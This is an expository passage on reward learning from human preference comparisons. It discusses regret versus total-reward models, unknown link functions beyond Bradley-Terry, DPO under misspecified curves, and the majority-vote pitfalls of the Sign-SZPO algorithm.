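A wrong assumption about how people make comparisons can be harmless or serious, depending on which rewards the designer allows. Suppose people compare regret, but the learner assumes they compare total reward. If the learner knows the value of a move and has to infer only the value of a coin, it concludes that a coin is worth −5 and would drive four extra moves to avoid one. If it can instead attach a reward to any move from one place to another, it can explain the preferences by adding a bonus for getting closer to the goal. In a game without chance events, this bonus is potential shaping, so the learner still ranks all policies correctly.

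Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in the earlier work, regret predicted real people's preferences better than total reward did, and the rewards inferred with it were closer to what people wanted. Those tests had no chance events. When outcomes depend on chance, a driver can make a bad decision and get lucky, for example by entering a tunnel that might lead to disaster and coming out beside the goal. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, while a third model, change in expected return, also includes the luck.

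The distinction matters more for systems that learn from comparisons of long tasks than for most language model training, which treats a whole answer as a single decision.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to fit the model rather than changing the model to fit people. They tried to change only how people turned what they wanted into a preference between clips, not what they wanted. In one experiment they showed people the total reward or regret of each clip, and the answers closely followed whichever one they showed. This can't work in practice, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the rewards. Training people to use one of the models also worked well in the game they trained on. When people had to apply the training to a new task, it stopped working for one of the two models, perhaps because the effort tired them. Rewording the question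 was the easiest method, but its effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

### Leaving the link unspecified

The Bradley-Terry formula combines two assumptions. The first, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as standard, is that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The second is that a specific curve, called the link function, turns this difference into a probability. Economists learned in the 1980s how to drop the second assumption in simple models of choice, and Kallus adapts their methods to language models.

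The curve matters if, for example, people barely notice small differences. In one of Kallus's test curves, people prefer the better of two answers 51 per cent of the time when the gap between them is 0.5 and 94 per cent of the time when it is 2. Someone who applied the Bradley-Terry formula to each pair separately would conclude that the second gap is nearly 80 times as large as the first, but it is four times as large.

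Comparisons among three or more answers can reveal the curve that relates reward gaps to preference percentages. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A to B, 70 per cent prefer B to C, and 80 per cent prefer A to C. The first two percentages are equal, so the reward gaps are equal too, and the gap between A and C is twice as large. For any pair of answers, an 80 per cent preference therefore means twice the gap that a 70 per cent preference does. Under Bradley-Terry, twice the gap would give 84 per cent. Kallus proves that with enough variety in such comparisons, the data determine the rewards up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt.

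That is enough to find the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within a set distance of the original model. A constant added to the reward for each prompt doesn't matter, because the model only chooses among answers to the same prompt. The scale of the reward doesn't matter either, because the distance limit determines how strongly the model should favour better answers. But the learner can't compare the quality of answers to different prompts, or weigh an improvement against a drawback that the reward doesn't measure. Bradley-Terry has the first limitation too, and avoids the second only if the designer knows the true β.

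Methods that leave the link unknown still assume a lot about people. They assume that better answers win more often, which wasn't true of the annotators in Horter and colleagues' test. One of Kallus's methods initially can't distinguish the right rewards from their exact opposites, so it picks the version that gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. This rules out the anti-rational person by assumption. The same curve must also apply to every pair of answers. If the curve can differ between pairs, and the learner knows only that the better answer wins more than half the time, Kallus doubts that the learner can recover more than which answer is better, except in very simple models.

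In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, all of Kallus's methods and DPO did well when people followed the Bradley-Terry curve. As people's curve moved away from Bradley-Terry, DPO got worse, and the best of Kallus's methods kept outperforming it. That method estimates the curve from how often people choose an answer at each predicted gap. A small test with a real language model gave similar results, but the method was unstable, and a simpler one that ranks pairs against other pairs was more reliable. This test used a reward model in place of people, so it doesn't show what curve real people follow.

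Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do not measure gaps. Their algorithm makes a small random change to a policy and asks judges to compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. It then moves the policy in the direction of the change if most judges prefer the new version, and in the opposite direction if they don't. In a simulated running task, it scored 8 per cent lower than the best competing method when the judges followed the Bradley-Terry curve that the competitor assumed, and 15 per cent higher when they followed a straight line instead.

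When the sizes of the reward gaps are unknown, a majority vote can reject the better policy. In Zhang and Ying's example, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes a gamble that yields 5 one time in five and nothing the rest of the time, which averages 1. The second policy is better by ε on average. But if judges see one run of each and always prefer the higher reward, it wins only about 20 per cent of the time when ε is near zero, and needs an ε above 0.375 to win a majority. A learner that knew the curve could work out how much better each winning run was and average the differences. Without the curve, judges would have to compare averages over many runs of each policy, and Zhang and Ying doubt that people can do this accurately.
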